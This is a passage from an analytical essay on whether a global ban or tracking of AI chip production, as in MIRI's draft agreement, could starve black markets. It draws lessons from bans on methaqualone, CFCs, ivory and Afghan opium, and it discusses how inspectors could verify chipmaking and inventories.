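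A universal ban would also make cases easier to prove. A warehouse in Kuala Lumpur with 1,000 Nvidia B200s may belong to a legitimate cloud company, so today the chips alone don't prove a crime. Under MIRI's draft, keeping that many chips outside a declared site is itself a breach. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2005) cites a similar argument about prohibition in general, made by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer. They argue that a government may find it easier to enforce a ban on a good than a tax on it, because banned goods are likely to be evidence of a crime in themselves, while enforcing a tax requires proof that somebody failed to pay. This advantage doesn't extend to holdings of up to 16 H100e, which MIRI's draft exempts.

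A universal ban would also require the country where the chips end up to help enforce it. Vendors in China can currently advertise export-controlled chips openly. As a founding member under MIRI's draft, China would have to find the clusters on its own territory and give inspectors 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Chinese police would then have reason to investigate an online offer of 300 chips.

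Scher and colleagues suggest that police could also pose as buyers or sellers. They rate such stings as very useful for finding clusters of about 16 to 100 H100e, which are too small for satellites to pick out. But they expect stings to work mainly within a country and against private actors. Stings would be little help if the government wanted the chips. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) raises the possibility that the United States and China would each "siphon a bit off to the side" before inspectors arrived.

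### What a higher price does

One economic objection is that scarcity raises prices. Each chip that still reached the black market would earn its seller more, so more people would be willing to steal one, bribe an inspector or keep an undeclared cluster to sell later.

The standard account of how illegal sellers respond to enforcement comes from research on drugs. In 1986 Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman proposed a model called "risks and prices". *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates and revises it. In the model, dealers charge more to compensate for the risk of prison or violence and to cover the cost of any drugs they lose, so enforcement works almost like a tax. If the police regularly seize a third of all drugs, dealers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume.

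Cocaine dealers can easily afford to replace seized shipments. Growing and refining the drug accounts for less than 1 per cent of its retail price, and a gram that sells for over $100 in Chicago costs barely $1 when it leaves Colombia. If a third of shipments are seized, a dealer has to send an extra half gram for every gram delivered, which adds about 50 cents at the Colombian price. Chips cost much more to replace. One broker in China charged $50,000 a chip, about double the manufacturer's price. Losing a third of all shipments would add $12,500 to the cost of each chip delivered, a quarter of that selling price. Seizures should therefore hurt chip smugglers more than cocaine dealers, even under export controls, but the smugglers can order replacements as long as the factories are running.

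Becker and colleagues give the mathematics. In their model, the expected cost of delivering one unit of an illegal good is

u = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

where c is the ordinary cost of producing it, A is what the seller spends on avoiding detection, p is the probability of being caught, and F is the penalty. Dividing by 1 − p allows for confiscated goods. If p is one third, the seller needs 1.5 units for every one sold, as in Caulkins and Reuter's example. Competition pushes the market price to u.

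The objection is right that a larger penalty raises the price and that sellers who escape capture then make more profit. But buyers also buy less at the higher price, so in this model the market shrinks even as those sellers earn more. How much it shrinks depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity for each 1 per cent rise in price. Becker and colleagues put it at about −½ for illegal drugs, though estimates vary a lot. With that elasticity, a 10 per cent rise in price makes users buy about 5 per cent less but spend nearly 5 per cent more in total, so more money and labour flow into the trade.

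The drug record doesn't fit the model very well. Caulkins and Reuter think an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was plausibly more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* also finds little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices, although the available studies are few and have serious problems. These findings are a good reason to doubt that heavier sentences alone would curb chip smuggling. The drug record is weaker evidence about the effect of halting chip production, because coca farmers could keep planting throughout those two decades.

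### When a higher price can bring back supply

In Becker and colleagues' main model, suppliers can always make another unit at the same basic cost, so if enforcement blocks one source, others can expand. *Sealing the Borders*, a study of drug interdiction, describes a similar pattern. When a campaign targeted marijuana shipped by sea from Colombia, smugglers seem to have switched to Mexican and American crops. Chip smugglers have a similar option under export controls. If officials close a route through Malaysia, the same factories can supply a buyer somewhere else.

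After a halt, a higher price can't produce new chips unless somebody has a secret factory, but it can still draw more chips out of the existing stock. In the illustration, b would have to rise from 0.2 to 1.7 per cent for the black market to get its original 340,000 H100e a year. That isn't obviously impossible, because if chips became many times more valuable, more guards might take bribes and more owners might sell the small holdings that MIRI's draft exempts.

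The stock couldn't support this for long, though, because buyers would be taking a fixed amount from a shrinking total. After ten years, b would have to be about 7 per cent. Confiscation would also do lasting damage to the supply. If the police seized a third of the chips leaking from a fixed stock, the only replacements would be other chips from that stock, whereas dealers can replace seized cocaine by making more.

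Heavier penalties might do less after a halt than before it, because the supply of chips would respond less to price. Becker and colleagues find that when supply responds little to price, a given cost imposed on sellers has a smaller effect on both price and quantity. Someone with an undeclared chip worth $1 million will probably still sell it if the expected punishment rises by $50,000, and the penalty will mostly reduce their profit. On this reasoning, inspectors should focus more on guarding declared chips and seizing undeclared ones.

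The price increase would depend mainly on the elasticity of demand for black-market chips, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose each H100e sells for $50,000 and a halt cuts black-market supply from 340,000 to 40,000 a year. If the elasticity were −½, as it is for drugs, and stayed the same over such a large change, the price would rise 72-fold to about $3.6 million, and sellers' combined revenue would grow from $17 billion to about $145 billion. With an elasticity of −2, the price would rise only to about $146,000, and revenue would fall to about $6 billion. The incentive to divert chips therefore depends heavily on who still wants them, though the higher figures are hardly a forecast.

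Many commercial buyers would probably leave the black market early because they could rent time on declared chips for permitted work, at least until wear made those chips scarce too. Anyone planning a forbidden training run would have no legal substitute, and a government might pay almost any price. CNAS (2023) expected smuggling to grow partly because the Chinese state, industry and military would want chips more as AI became more powerful. It also expected the gap to widen between the chips legally available in China and those sold elsewhere. A ban would largely stop that gap from widening, since no newer chips would appear anywhere, but the military would still have its reasons for wanting computing power.

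Even a very high price might not make the market disappear. Caulkins and Reuter distinguish a price spike from a shortage in which buyers can't find the product at any price. When oil reached $147 a barrel in July 2008, motorists could always buy petrol, but during the 1973 embargo they sometimes couldn't. Caulkins and Reuter think such shortages are rare. They also suspect that enforcement can more easily prevent a mass market from forming than shrink an existing one, and they offer no example of a mass drug market that enforcement shrank to a small one. China already has dozens of chip vendors, so a ban would have to shrink an existing market. But it would also stop production, which drug enforcement has not done.

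Governments could also try to outbid the smugglers. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips from their owners, including broken ones, which somebody might otherwise repair and use in secret. But if the black-market price rose to $146,000 a chip, buying a full exempt holding of 16 would cost about $2.3 million. At $3.6 million a chip, it would cost nearly $58 million.

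## Have worldwide bans starved other black markets?

Four past attempts to cut off the supply of contraband help in judging a ban on AI chips. They targeted methaqualone (a sedative), chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals), ivory, and Afghan opium. Governments ended the lawful manufacture of methaqualone and CFCs, as a production halt would for chips. The ivory ban stopped international trade but let countries keep their domestic markets. Opium was already illegal almost everywhere, and the Taliban went after farmers in Afghanistan, which grew most of it. Four hand-picked cases can't show how often bans succeed, but they do show where supply came from when bans failed to stop it completely.

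### Closing the methaqualone factories

American doctors began prescribing methaqualone, best known by the brand name Quaalude, in the mid-1960s. By 1981 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ranked its abuse second only to marijuana's, according to Frontline's *the quaalude lesson*, a web page accompanying a television documentary on methamphetamine. The agency estimated that 20 million pills were on the street in 1980 and expected the number to double within a year.

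For most of the 1970s the United States tried to control the drug without ending its manufacture. According to Points, a blog about the history of alcohol and drugs, the DEA limited domestic production with quotas that it lowered every year. The illicit market continued, supplied by thefts from factories and warehouses and by doctors who wrote prescriptions too freely. The quotas were much like monitored chip production with a falling cap, although the DEA couldn't track each pill as inspectors might track each chip.

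The quota reached zero in 1981, when the last American manufacturer stopped production. Counterfeit pills still came from South America, but their makers needed methaqualone powder from factories in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China. Gene Haislip, a senior DEA official, travelled to the countries with these factories and persuaded each government to shut down the trade. By 1984 the pills had almost disappeared from the American market.

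This case comes closest of the four to what advocates of a production halt hope for, but the evidence is thin. Frontline relies largely on the DEA's account, including an interview with Haislip. In the same few years, doctors were turning to other sleeping pills and Congress tightened the law, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse came from closing the factories. In South Africa, where users know methaqualone as Mandrax, an illegal market outlasted the American one by decades.

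The DEA estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the world's methaqualone ended up in the illegal trade, so closing the factories deprived few patients of the drug. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have taken only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a ban on AI chips would mostly affect lawful users, and governments would presumably be much slower to agree to it.

The DEA tried the same approach when methamphetamine spread on the West Coast in the mid-1980s. The drug's key ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, also came from a few large manufacturers, and Haislip and his colleagues were confident that a law controlling them would work, but it didn't. One important difference was that drug companies needed the same ingredients for cold medicines, so the factories stayed open and traffickers could divert some of their output. If that explains the failure, having few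 producers isn't enough to cut off a black market while they keep selling to lawful buyers. Monitored production would need much better tracking than the DEA had for cold medicines.

### CFCs before and after the phase-out

Manufacturers used CFCs as coolants in refrigerators and car air conditioners, and used one of them, CFC-11, to make insulating foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries had to end almost all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

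In the years between those deadlines, smugglers took CFCs from countries where factories could still make them to the United States and Europe, where millions of older cars and cooling systems still used them. Some labelled new CFCs as recycled, because importers could legally trade recycled ones. Chip smugglers today also disguise illegal shipments as legal ones.

The 2010 deadline closed the lawful factories, but some producers later started up in secret. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced the new emissions using two monitoring stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, both stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations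 outside Asia recorded no such rise. The researchers then used models of air movement to work out where the gas had come from.

"Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations" reports that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to Nature Asia, the researchers concluded that the cause was probably new, undeclared production and use. The excess over those last four years comes to about 28,000 tonnes. The secret factories probably made more than that, because much of the CFC-11 in foam stays there for decades.

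Eastern China accounted for only about 40 to 60 per cent of the recent rise in global emissions. Nobody could say with confidence where the rest came from, partly because gaps in the monitoring network make regional emissions hard to detect. An article in The Conversation (2019) pointed to this problem and called for more stations.

Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to roughly their level before 2013. Enforcement succeeded only after several years of illegal production, and it required instruments that could detect a violation from another country. The foam makers who went back to CFC-11 had lawful alternatives and apparently broke the ban for ordinary commercial reasons. The chemical was also simple enough for small firms to make. A buyer of banned chips might have a far stronger motive, but couldn't make them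 in a small local factory.

### Ivory and the legal sales

In 1989 CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned international trade in ivory but let each country decide whether to allow sales within its borders. Poaching slowed markedly for several years and many elephant populations recovered, but poaching was rising again by the mid-1990s.

*International Ban on Ivory Sales and Its Effects on Elephant Poaching* (Lemieux and Clarke, 2009) compares elephant numbers in 37 African countries in the decade before the ban and the 18 years after it. Africa's total rose after the ban, but some countries kept losing elephants. Numbers fell by 31 per cent in the 11 countries that had a civil war and grew by 62 per cent in 17 peaceful ones. Lemieux and Clarke attribute most of the continuing losses to unregulated domestic ivory markets in or near the countries losing elephants, because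 poachers need somewhere to sell at a price that justifies the risk.

War, corruption and open markets often occur together, so this kind of comparison can't separate their effects very well. The explanation is still plausible, and it counts against a chip ban with large exemptions. If owners may keep and sell up to 16 H100e, or if a few states outside the agreement allow open trading, thieves would have an open market for stolen chips.

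People have long disputed whether lawful sales also help smugglers. In July 2008 CITES announced that China and Japan could buy ivory from the stockpiles of four African governments. That autumn China bought 62 tonnes and Japan 45. Supporters of the sale expected legal ivory to draw customers away from poachers.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, argue that the legal ivory sale increased black-market activity. They estimate that illegal ivory production rose by about 66 per cent when CITES announced the sale, and that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 per cent. They suggest that legal ivory could hide poached ivory, making smuggling cheaper, and that a legal market could make ivory more respectable, attracting new buyers.

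Hsiang and Sekar's poaching figures come from a CITES programme that records elephant carcasses at sites across Africa and Asia and calculates the share at each site that were killed illegally. They gave every site equal weight when averaging these shares, whether rangers had found two carcasses there or 300. CITES Technical Advisory Group's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016) argues that this equal weighting produced the jump. The group gave more weight to sites with more carcasses and found a steady rise from 2006 to 2011, apart from a brief dip in 2009. On that reading, poaching was already increasing before the sale.

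*To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, by Do, Levchenko and Ma, looks for the source of the disagreement and finds that the jump appears only at small sites. Seven large sites, out of 77, account for just over half of the illegally killed elephants in the data. At small sites, the share of carcasses attributed to poachers is also very sensitive to error. If rangers find three carcasses and judge that poachers killed one, the share is a third, and attributing one more to poachers doubles it to two thirds. Do and colleagues calculate that reclassifying just seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found in 2008 would make the jump statistically insignificant. They also found no marked change in ivory prices that year in either Africa or China.

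Hsiang and Sekar answered their critics in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016). They say that a correctly weighted analysis gives almost the same result as their own, and that the critics' combined measure has no useful meaning. They also checked 16 other possible causes of the increase and found no similar jump in any. They describe the sale as a trigger but not the only cause.

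The critics have the better case about total poaching, because an average that counts tiny and huge sites equally is a poor guide to the total. But Do and colleagues concede that carcass counts partly reflect how accessible a site is and how well funded its patrols are, so weighting by them can also mislead. The price evidence is also less decisive than it looks, since cheaper smuggling would lower prices in China while stronger demand would raise them. The 2008 sale is therefore weak evidence that lawful trade feeds a black market. It is no evidence that lawful trade shrinks one, since nobody in this dispute found that the 107 tonnes of legal ivory reduced poaching.

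Even if Hsiang and Sekar are right, their result would apply only partly to chips. A poached tusk looks like a legal one once it is in a shop. If chip production were monitored, inspectors would have a record of each chip, so a diverted one would be harder to pass off as legal.

Ivory also gives some evidence about whether old stock supplies a black market, since governments and private owners held plenty of ivory from before the ban. *Radiocarbon dating of seized ivory confirms rapid decline in African elephant populations* (Cerling, Barnette and colleagues, 2016) reports the ages of 231 pieces from 14 large seizures made between 2002 and 2014. Nuclear tests in the early 1960s nearly doubled the radioactive carbon in the air, and the level has fallen steadily since, so the carbon in the newest layer of a tusk shows roughly when the elephant died. About 90 per cent of the pieces came from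 elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure, and only one came from an elephant that had died more than six years before.

So smugglers hardly touched the stockpiles. Governments may have guarded them well, which would be encouraging for declared chips. Or smugglers may have had no reason to bother while they could pay somebody to kill another elephant. Chip smugglers couldn't get new chips after a production halt, so we can learn little from the ivory record about how hard they would try to get existing ones. The sample also covers only large shipments, mostly of African ivory on its way abroad, and may miss old pieces sold within consumer countries.

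### Afghan opium and its stockpiles

The Taliban have banned poppy growing twice. Their first ban, in July 2000, cut the next year's harvest by about 90%, but they lost power at the end of 2001 and farmers soon planted again. Losing one harvest was not enough to show how long existing stocks can supply a market.

The second ban, announced in April 2022, has lasted longer. Afghanistan had been producing around 80 per cent of the world's illicit opium. The estimates below come from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Its *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) contains the figures for 2023 to 2025, and Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) contains those for 2026.

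| Year | Area under poppy (hectares) | Opium produced (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |
| 2026 | Just over 43,000 | Just under 1,500 |

Other countries didn't make up the difference. UNODC's *Global Opium Cultivation and Production* puts world output in 2025 at 2,100 tonnes, more than 70 per cent below 2022. Myanmar doubled its production between 2020 and 2025 and became the largest producer, but the increase was far too small to replace the Afghan crop. Poppies can grow in many countries without advanced technology, so the drop in world output is fairly good evidence that stopping a dominant producer can cut supply for several years.

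Much less changed at first for people who used the drug, because traders had stored opium. Stocks of opiates were about 13,200 tonnes at the end of 2022, which UNODC (2025) thought might meet demand for Afghan opiates until 2027. KabulNow (2026) quotes a later UNODC estimate that the stocks in Afghanistan would last until the end of 2026. The 13,200 tonnes equalled only about two harvests of the 2022 size, but they could last around four years because Afghanistan had apparently been growing much more than its customers used.

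The price of opium in Afghanistan rose from $75 a kilogram in 2022 to $750 in 2024. Few farmers could benefit. According to UNODC's *Afghanistan opium survey 2023* (2023), farmers sell about 80 per cent of a harvest within the same year, usually to pay for food, medical care or debts. The profits went mainly to big traders and exporters in organised crime. A chip ban would offer similar profits to anyone who hid chips before it took effect, and the months of negotiation would give them time to hide them.

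Stocks eased the shortage but didn't prevent it. In 12 important markets for Afghan heroin, the price of a pure gram nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, from about $250 to almost $500. The higher price of opium directly explains little of this. A gram of heroin takes roughly ten grams of opium, which at Afghan prices cost about 75 cents in 2022 and $7.50 in 2024. Most of the increase must have come from later in the supply chain, which suggests that heroin itself had become scarce. Heroin seizures also fell in 2024 to their lowest level since 2002, though seizures depend on police effort as well as on supply.

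The opium harvest grew fivefold in 2026. Higher earnings for farmers who got away with growing poppy help explain why. UNODC's estimates of farmers' total opium income imply that a hectare earned about $6,000 in 2022 and $13,000 in 2025. Some farmers now hide small plots in cereal fields or behind compound walls, and others stagger their planting so that inspectors don't see the whole crop at once. The Taliban say they destroyed 22,000 hectares of poppy in 2026. A Taliban spokesman, Abdul Mateen Qani, rejected the UN's findings, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026).

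Production in 2026 was still only about a quarter of its level before the ban, but the new opium is arriving just as the old stocks run low, which is bad timing for the Taliban. A ban on a crop that farmers can grow in a season has to hold every year, and scarcity raises the reward for breaking it. A halt in chip production would have this weakness only if somebody could run a secret factory.

### How closely these goods resemble AI chips

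None of the four goods resembles AI chips in every respect, and the differences don't all point the same way.

| Feature | Methaqualone | CFCs | Ivory | Afghan opium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible producers | A few lawful factories, plus illegal labs | Many chemical firms | Anyone who can kill an elephant | Very many farmers | Very few factories |
| Difficulty of manufacture | Moderate | Fairly low | Low | Low | Extremely high |
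| Durability | Gone once taken | Works for years and leaks slowly | Lasts for generations | Keeps for years, gone once taken | Works for years, then fails |
| Ease of hiding | Easy | Easy to ship, but emissions are detectable | Fairly easy | Stores easy, large fields hard | Single chips easy, large clusters hard |
| Substitutes | Other sedatives | Other coolants and foaming agents | Few, for buyers who want real ivory | Synthetic opioids | Rented chips for permitted work; slower hardware otherwise |

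Methaqualone is the closest match to AI chips in its small number of producers. An official could visit every country that made the powder, and could do the same for advanced chips because TSMC fabricates most of the logic chips inside them. But the comparison fails on economic value, because methaqualone was a minor product for its makers, while AI chips are among the most valuable goods in the world. Their makers and host governments would therefore resist a ban much harder.

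Methaqualone is again the closest match for AI chips in difficulty of manufacture, but not a very close one. Illegal labs in the United States made it, and labs elsewhere kept South Africa supplied. Nobody has made advanced chips in a hidden workshop. This difference favours a ban more than any other, since secret production kept the ivory trade going, brought back CFC-11 and is now reviving Afghan opium.

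Chips' durability, however, makes their black market harder to starve. The closest comparison is CFCs in cooling systems, which work for years, leak slowly, and can be recovered from scrapped equipment and reused. Opium is a misleading comparison because a stockpile runs down as people use it, whereas a chip that reaches the black market in the first year of a ban may still be running in the fifth. Chips do eventually fail, unlike ivory, which hardly ages.

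Poppy growing is the closest match to AI chips in ease of hiding, because large fields show up in satellite images but small plots can pass for something else. UNODC found that cumin and poppy look alike even in very detailed images of northern Kandahar, so surveyors have to check on the ground. Inspectors would similarly struggle to tell a small AI cluster from an ordinary server room. But a cluster would be easier to hide than a field, because its owner could switch it off or move it by lorry when inspectors approach. Chips also give off nothing as distinctive as CFC-11, which a station in another country can identify in the air.

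Which earlier ban is the closest match on substitutes depends on who is buying the chips. Most companies would be like the manufacturers that gave up CFCs, since they could rent declared chips instead, although some foam makers went back to the banned chemical. Heroin users may switch too. Amu TV (2026) reports a UN warning that the shortage could push them towards more dangerous synthetic opioids. Someone who wants to do a forbidden training run is more like a collector who insists on real ivory, although slower hardware might be enough for a buyer who is willing to wait.

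All four markets sold mainly to private customers. A government seeking AI chips could wait longer than those customers and protect its smugglers from the police, as states with secret nuclear programmes have done.

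## Could chip production be stopped or fully tracked?

The case for a ban has so far relied on the assumptions that nobody can run a hidden chip factory and that governments could close the lawful factories or account for everything they make. Both assumptions depend on very few companies being able to make AI chips. Only a few companies can carry out some steps in the process, but other steps are much less concentrated.

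### From a design to a server

Epoch AI lists Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as the four leading American designers of AI chips, and Huawei and Cambricon lead in China. Their designs are computer files, which a ban can't easily contain, so control has to start with the machines and factories that turn the designs into hardware.

Factories build circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto each wafer, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 of the standard type in 2026 and planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85. Capacity may rise by a further 30 per cent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). ASML still can't keep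 up with demand (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026).

TSMC makes most advanced logic chips, and Samsung and Intel make most of the rest. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the five-nanometre process used to make most AI chips. Some newer chips, such as Google's TPUv7, use the next generation of the process, so inspectors would have to keep their list of plants up to date.

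High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for 63 per cent of component costs by the end of 2025, compared with 13 or 14 per cent for the logic.

Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative with comparable scale or yield. Epoch AI estimates that the world's CoWoS capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, compared with 13,000 to 16,000 two years earlier.

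Server assembly is the least concentrated step. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Supermicro all do it, and many smaller firms could. Most known smuggling cases involve finished servers, so inspectors would need to register each chip before it is installed in one.

### Following a chip through the factories

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be difficult to find, and several small ones can increasingly train a model together, but every chip comes from the same few factories. Inspectors could begin at once by counting chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would need fewer inspections, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

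*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sets out the most detailed inspection scheme, with most of its methods taken from nuclear inspections. To catch a factory making more chips than it reports, inspectors would put instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitor purchases of materials, and check what leaves the site. To find undeclared machines, they would compare the building with its floor plans and look for hidden rooms. Cameras and GPS devices would track shipments. At the data centre, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

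Checking what leaves the site has a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union each sent 30 people to live beside the other's missile assembly plants and examine anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. An AI chip without its server fits in a coat pocket, so guards at a chip factory would have to search people as well as lorries.

Inspectors can compare the records of several companies, an advantage the missile monitors lacked. An H100 needs a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and five working stacks of HBM. Somebody who hid 1,000 dies at TSMC would also need 5,000 stacks from a memory maker and time on a packaging line. If the companies' records agree, a large theft from one of them is unlikely to have produced usable chips.

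A factory could evade this accounting by reporting working dies as scrap. Suppose it makes 12.5 million dies a year, of which 80 per cent work. If it reports that only 79 per cent work, it can divert 125,000 working dies. MIRI's rule counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and it would therefore have to cover dies that fail their first test. Inspectors would also need to know who each order is really for, since TSMC appears to have made dies for Huawei's AI chips on another company's orders.

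Once the chips are in data centres, the work of checking them depends on how small a loss inspectors want to notice. If M chips are missing from a register of N, the chance that a random check of n chips finds at least one gap is

1 − (1 − M/N)ⁿ

Baker uses a version of this formula. For a register of 20 million chips and a 90 per cent chance of noticing, it gives these results:

| Chips missing | Chips to check |
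|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 |
| 100 | 460,000 |
| 17 | 2.7 million |

For comparison, Baker estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency examines around 140,000 items a year during inventories at nuclear facilities. An agency of similar size could catch a theft of 1,000 chips, but it could not rely on random visits to detect the loss of 17 H100s, which would be enough to exceed MIRI's limit. For that it would need constant surveillance or an unfakeable electronic roll call of every chip.

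### Telling AI chips from phone chips

Chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers come from the same advanced factories as AI chips. Epoch AI found that the four big American AI chip designers used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, but more than 90 per cent of its CoWoS packaging and, by value, more than 90 per cent of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Closing the HBM and packaging lines would therefore affect almost nothing except AI, whereas closing the logic factories would also stop the phone industry.

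Inspectors would still have to watch the logic factories in case somebody stored dies to package later. Each chip design needs its own set of masks, the stencils through which a lithography machine projects the pattern. Inspectors could register every set and check that the factory used no others. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests examining a sample of chips midway through production to check that they contain agreed control mechanisms. This would also reveal a different chip from the one on the order. Die size is another clue, since the die of an H100 measures 814 square millimetres, about eight times as much as a typical phone processor.

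A manufacturer could split an AI chip into several small dies that look more like phone chips, but it would then need the packaging lines to join them. Those lines would have little lawful work under a halt, so an active one would attract attention.

High-end gaming cards are harder to classify by the features suggested in the notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they have large dies and matrix-multiplication circuits but use ordinary graphics memory. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so 50 to 160 consumer machines would match 16 H100s. Exempting gaming cards from a halt would leave a legal supply of weaker AI chips, while including them would close a consumer market with tens of millions of customers.

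Inspectors also couldn't define an AI chip by the name of its memory. Tom's Hardware reported in January 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 series uses the company's own memory types, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0. A limit on how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory would be harder to evade than a ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Tracking compared with a halt

In the earlier illustration, a halt leaked only slightly less in its first year than tracking that worked well. But tracking has to work at every handover, millions of times a year. Under a halt, a single B200 with a recent production date is enough to show that somebody has broken the agreement.

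Halting AI chip production would save less inspection work, compared with tracking it, than it might seem. Nobody would have to follow new AI chips to data centres, but inspectors would have to stay in the logic and memory factories for as long as these make anything else. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, each report fewer than 20 modern plants. A permanent team of 30 at each one, as at the missile plants, would total fewer than 2,400 people. The governments concerned could afford this, and they would need most of these inspectors whether they halted production or tracked it.

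Stopping chip production would do far more economic damage than tracking it. Tracking would cause some delays and reduce secrecy, while a cap on output would limit the industry's growth. Spending on components for AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the finished chips sell for far more than their parts cost. ASML made a profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, much of it due to AI. Memory makers would lose least, because they could switch some HBM lines to ordinary memory, which is also in short supply. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would bear much of the cost of a halt, but under MIRI's draft none of them would initially have a seat on the Executive Council.

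How long a restart takes depends on what the companies keep. A logic die normally leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so an idle line with its staff and machines intact might deliver chips within half a year. The logic factories would hardly need restarting, since they would have kept making phone chips. If companies scrapped their packaging and HBM lines, they would have to build new ones. A cleanroom, the dust-free hall that holds the machines, usually takes about two years to build, although Notebookcheck reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has been finishing them in 12 months. MIRI's estimate of a decade or more applies only if the world dismantled the whole supply chain.

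A quick restart is useful if the ban is temporary, but it also helps a government that plans to break the ban. Tracking is more vulnerable to this, because a state that left the agreement could keep its factories running at full speed and stop reporting where the chips went. Scher and colleagues want a cap on yearly output partly for this reason. A halt that kept the production lines in working order would give other states a few months' warning.

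Either arrangement needs access to Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its manufacturing and which China claims as its own territory. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a party but accepts international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar agreement for chips. This is a reasonable precedent, though Taiwan's nuclear facilities were never as important to its economy or security as TSMC is.

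### Secret factories

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a halt is feasible because there are so few plants. They also argue that nobody could replace those plants in secret today, since a factory for leading AI chips is too large and complex. They expect this to remain true for some years.

China has spent heavily and openly on its own lithography industry and still has nothing to match ASML. According to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), ASML's chief executive said in October that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress. The head of a rival company isn't a neutral judge, and Heise's *Lithography systems* describes the Chinese firms as gradually advancing. But if a large state hasn't matched ASML while working openly, a smaller group is very unlikely to do so in secret.

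Koopmanschap and Barten add that secret chip production becomes easier as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Better training methods would let somebody build a dangerous model with fewer or slower chips, and slower chips need less advanced factories. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, did about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, an eighth of an H100's speed, and TSMC made it without EUV machines. About 127 V100s match the speed of 16 H100s. A wafer holds around 60 dies of that size, so two perfect wafers would nearly be enough, and 22 would be enough if nine dies in ten were defective. A cluster that small would require very little manufacturing, though the work would be fairly difficult and the chips would also need memory.

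By this estimate, factory size is a weak barrier at MIRI's threshold, and the main barrier is the difficulty of the manufacturing process. Many more companies can make chips of the V100's generation than can make an H100. A cheat might therefore use part of a legal factory that makes chips for cars or routers instead of building a hidden one. Scher and colleagues' definition of advanced chips covers even older processes, back to 28 nanometres, but inspecting every factory of that kind would take far more people than watching TSMC's newest plants.

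Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres will become a problem before hidden factories do, because even a small chip factory is larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplies. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, while a factory needs cleanrooms, specialised chemicals and a lithography machine whose maker knows who bought it. They are probably right, but in a ban lasting decades a factory would matter more than its size suggests, because it could keep replacing chips as they wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips. That would help with new machines, but used ones already in circulation would be much harder to track. MIRI's draft also restricts research into chip fabrication, to keep chips from becoming easier to make.

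### China's own factories

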